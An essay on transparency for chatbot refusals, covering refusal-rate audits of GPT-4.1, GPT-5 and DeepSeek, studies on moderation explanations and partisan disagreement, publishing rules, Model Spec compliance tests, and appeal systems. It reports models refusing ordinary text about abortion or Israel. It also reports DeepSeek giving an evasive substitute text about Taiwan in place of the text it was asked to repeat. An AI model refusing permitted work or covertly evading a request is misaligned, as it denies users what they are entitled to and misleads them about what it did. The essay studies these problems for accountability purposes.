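In August 2025, GPT-4.1 refused text about Israel more often, and its refusal rate for text about Israel's global image reached 60 percent. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may test policy changes on one model at a time. The rise could also have been an unplanned effect of a technical update to GPT-4.1.

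The researchers examined a rise in refusals about abortion more closely. In early September 2025, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20 percent, though this amounted to only two pages. About a week later, GPT-4.1 reached 30 percent. Texas legislators had just passed a bill letting private citizens sue distributors of abortion pills. To find out whether chance explained the refusals, Dai and colleagues repeated four of the prompts 100 times each:

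| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular test | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

In its other 12 attempts at "Abortion", the model didn't openly refuse but still avoided repeating the text. Chance therefore can't explain why these pages kept triggering refusals. The evidence that refusals increased is weaker, because nobody had run the same 100 repeats in August. A single attempt can also miss frequent refusals. The regular test recorded none for the page on anti-abortion movements, which the model refused three times out of four. The researchers acknowledge that only the timing supports the link to Texas.

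Cost limits how thorough such monitoring can be. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in fees. Repeating every prompt 100 times would raise the cost above $1 million. AI companies could easily give auditors free access, as long as the companies didn't also choose what to test or whether to publish the results.

Counting refusals can also make a model look more open than it is. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan. By April it replied with a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A tally of explicit refusals would count this change as an improvement. AI Watchman leaves such evasions out of its rates because detecting them takes a lot of manual work. The problem will grow as companies replace flat refusals with partial answers. Official statistics would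 need to count evasions too, as the Oversight Board did in its study.

### Whether explanations make a restriction seem fair

The best evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, where moderators remove many posts and explain only some of the removals. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and found that people who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated tools worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for chatbots. But the study wasn't an experiment, and moderators may have explained removals mainly to people who seemed willing to learn.

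Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. This supports both publishing rules and explaining decisions, although people who read the rules may be more cooperative to begin with.

Reddit users who learn why a post was removed can write an acceptable one next time. Chatbot users who learn why the chatbot won't write a poem can also rephrase their request, but they have no community to rejoin and may not care what the chatbot's rules are. A provocateur wants the refusal, so an explanation is more likely to affect the people who see it posted online.

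The explanation also has to be true and complete. When the America.gov chatbot refused to discuss past elections, it described the limit but didn't say who had set it or why. OpenAI sets a higher standard for omissions required by local law, under which its models should tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why.

Even a prompt and honest explanation may not end a dispute. Google's account of Gemini's strange pictures confirmed the behavior that many critics objected to, but President Trump's executive order on "woke AI" cited very similar examples the following year.

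### Agreeing on the facts but not on the rule

Openness works best on people who have misunderstood something. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested how much of the American argument over removing false posts comes from misunderstanding. In summer 2021 they showed each of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two political headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false.

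| Share of responses | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

The researchers considered three explanations for the gap. People might disagree about whether a headline is false, want to keep falsehoods that help their own side, or hold different principles about removing anything.

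Participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, so some disagreement about the facts remained. But Appel and colleagues found that among people who agreed a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Democrats showed some favouritism, wanting to remove 75 percent of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64 percent of those that suited their own party, while Republicans treated both kinds alike. Most of the gap between the parties therefore seems to come from different principles about removing false headlines.

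In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) also found that partisan differences remained among people with accurate beliefs. In their scenario about Holocaust denial, people in all partisan groups largely agreed on the facts, but Appel and colleagues note that support for removing the denial still differed by 30 percent between the parties.

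Someone who objects to deleting a post may not mind if a chatbot declines to write one, and both studies asked about hypothetical cases. But if the same division applies to chatbots, a company could convince everyone that its model refuses false claims from both parties equally, and many Republicans who understood that rule correctly would still reject it and call the refusals censorship.

These attitudes can change. Appel and colleagues cite research from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger supporters of protecting free speech. They suggest people may find it easier to agree on procedures for the whole system than on what to do with a particular post. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

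### Whether detailed rules help provocateurs

One objection to publishing rules is that provocateurs can use them to find requests a model will refuse. Anyone who has read the Model Spec knows that ChatGPT should refuse to write a letter persuading young Black men to support abortion bans. An activist could ask for that letter and post the refusal as proof that ChatGPT censors opponents of abortion, without mentioning the rule about targeting.

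The rule published in the Spec is more useful to everyone else than to the activist, who can easily find refusals by trial and error. A sceptic can look it up and ask for a letter persuading the same men to oppose the bans. If ChatGPT refuses, the sceptic can post that refusal in reply, but if it writes the letter, the activist has found a real disparity. If the rule were secret, neither of them could say which requests should get the same response.

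The objection to publishing rules is much stronger when they concern dangerous information. A precise list of the laboratory details that a model won't give would help someone trying to assemble them. OpenAI keeps some of its detailed policies confidential for this reason and publishes only the general rule. That seems right, but a company could also hide an embarrassing political rule by calling it a security matter. To guard against this, companies could let outside auditors read the confidential policies and confirm that they cover only what the company says they do.

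### Whether published rules become broken promises

Another objection is that a published rule makes every mistake look like dishonesty. If OpenAI has published a rule against refusing harmless requests and ChatGPT refuses one, a critic can accuse the company of breaking a promise as well as making a mistake.

There will be plenty of cases where models break their published rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering every part of the Model Spec that applies to text. The conversations used everyday requests rather than tricks. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply against the Spec and a short guide to what counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent, which means GPT-5.4 Thinking failed nearly 80 of the tests.

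Few of those failures would cause a political scandal. The tests also check, for example, whether a chatbot told to answer in a single haiku writes three. OpenAI didn't weight the results by importance or by how often people make each request, and older models lost marks for breaking rules that OpenAI wrote after it had trained them. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses a political request.

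Publishing the failure rate is still the best answer to the objection. If a company presents its rules as a target and reports how often its models miss it, a single miss is no longer surprising. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a target, but its post about the Spec is much less likely to spread than a screenshot of a miss. The company could show the failure rate where people will see it, such as beside the button for reporting a bad answer.

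Publishing rules is worth some embarrassment to a company because critics can then cite a particular sentence instead of making a general charge of bias, and the company can check the claim. Written rules also make it harder to change a model's behavior quietly. If OpenAI decided to stop its models from discussing abortion, it would have to amend the Model Spec or let its models openly violate it.

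### Appeals

Someone who thinks a refusal was wrong can usually only try again or complain in public. With an appeal button, they could instead ask a reviewer to compare the refusal with the published rules and get an answer within a day or so. People who only wanted what they asked for, such as a poem, would then have less reason to post about the refusal.

Letting users appeal refusals need not be expensive. If a chatbot refused a million requests a day and users appealed one refusal in every thousand, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers, at ten minutes per case. A campaign could flood the system with thousands of identical appeals, but reviewers could decide those together.

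As with Anthropic's account bans, the share of decisions a company reverses doesn't show whether its reviews are good. Publishing a random sample of decisions, with the users' consent and their names removed, would let readers judge for themselves. An outside body could decide the hardest cases, as the Oversight Board does for Meta.

Appeals won't satisfy a committed provocateur, who could exploit either result, as AfD politicians did with Twitter's decisions. But unlike a bare screenshot, a rejected appeal would give other readers a written explanation that they can compare with the rule and with decisions about the other side.

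### Trust from people who oppose the rule

Some people will never approve of a safety measure, however well a company explains it. Someone might believe, for example, that adults should be able to get any information they ask for, including laboratory steps for making a virus more contagious. If public trust means approval, a company that refuses such requests cannot earn that person's trust.

She could still trust the company in a narrower sense. Even if she dislikes the rule, she might believe that the company refuses those steps to everyone, whatever their politics, and doesn't use the rule as an excuse to avoid debate about where COVID-19 came from.

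Openness about a rule can realistically lead people who dislike it to believe, correctly, that it applies to everyone. Researchers could measure this kind of trust by giving supporters and opponents the rule's published text and 50 sample requests, and asking them to predict which ones the chatbot will refuse. If both groups predict well, the rule is clear and the model follows it. The researchers could then ask each group whether its political rivals get the same treatment, and check the answers against a paired test.

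Trust should also depend on what the tests find. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, so a company that publishes evidence of its own bias will probably lose some trust. If the evidence is accurate, people are right to trust the chatbot less until the company fixes the problem.
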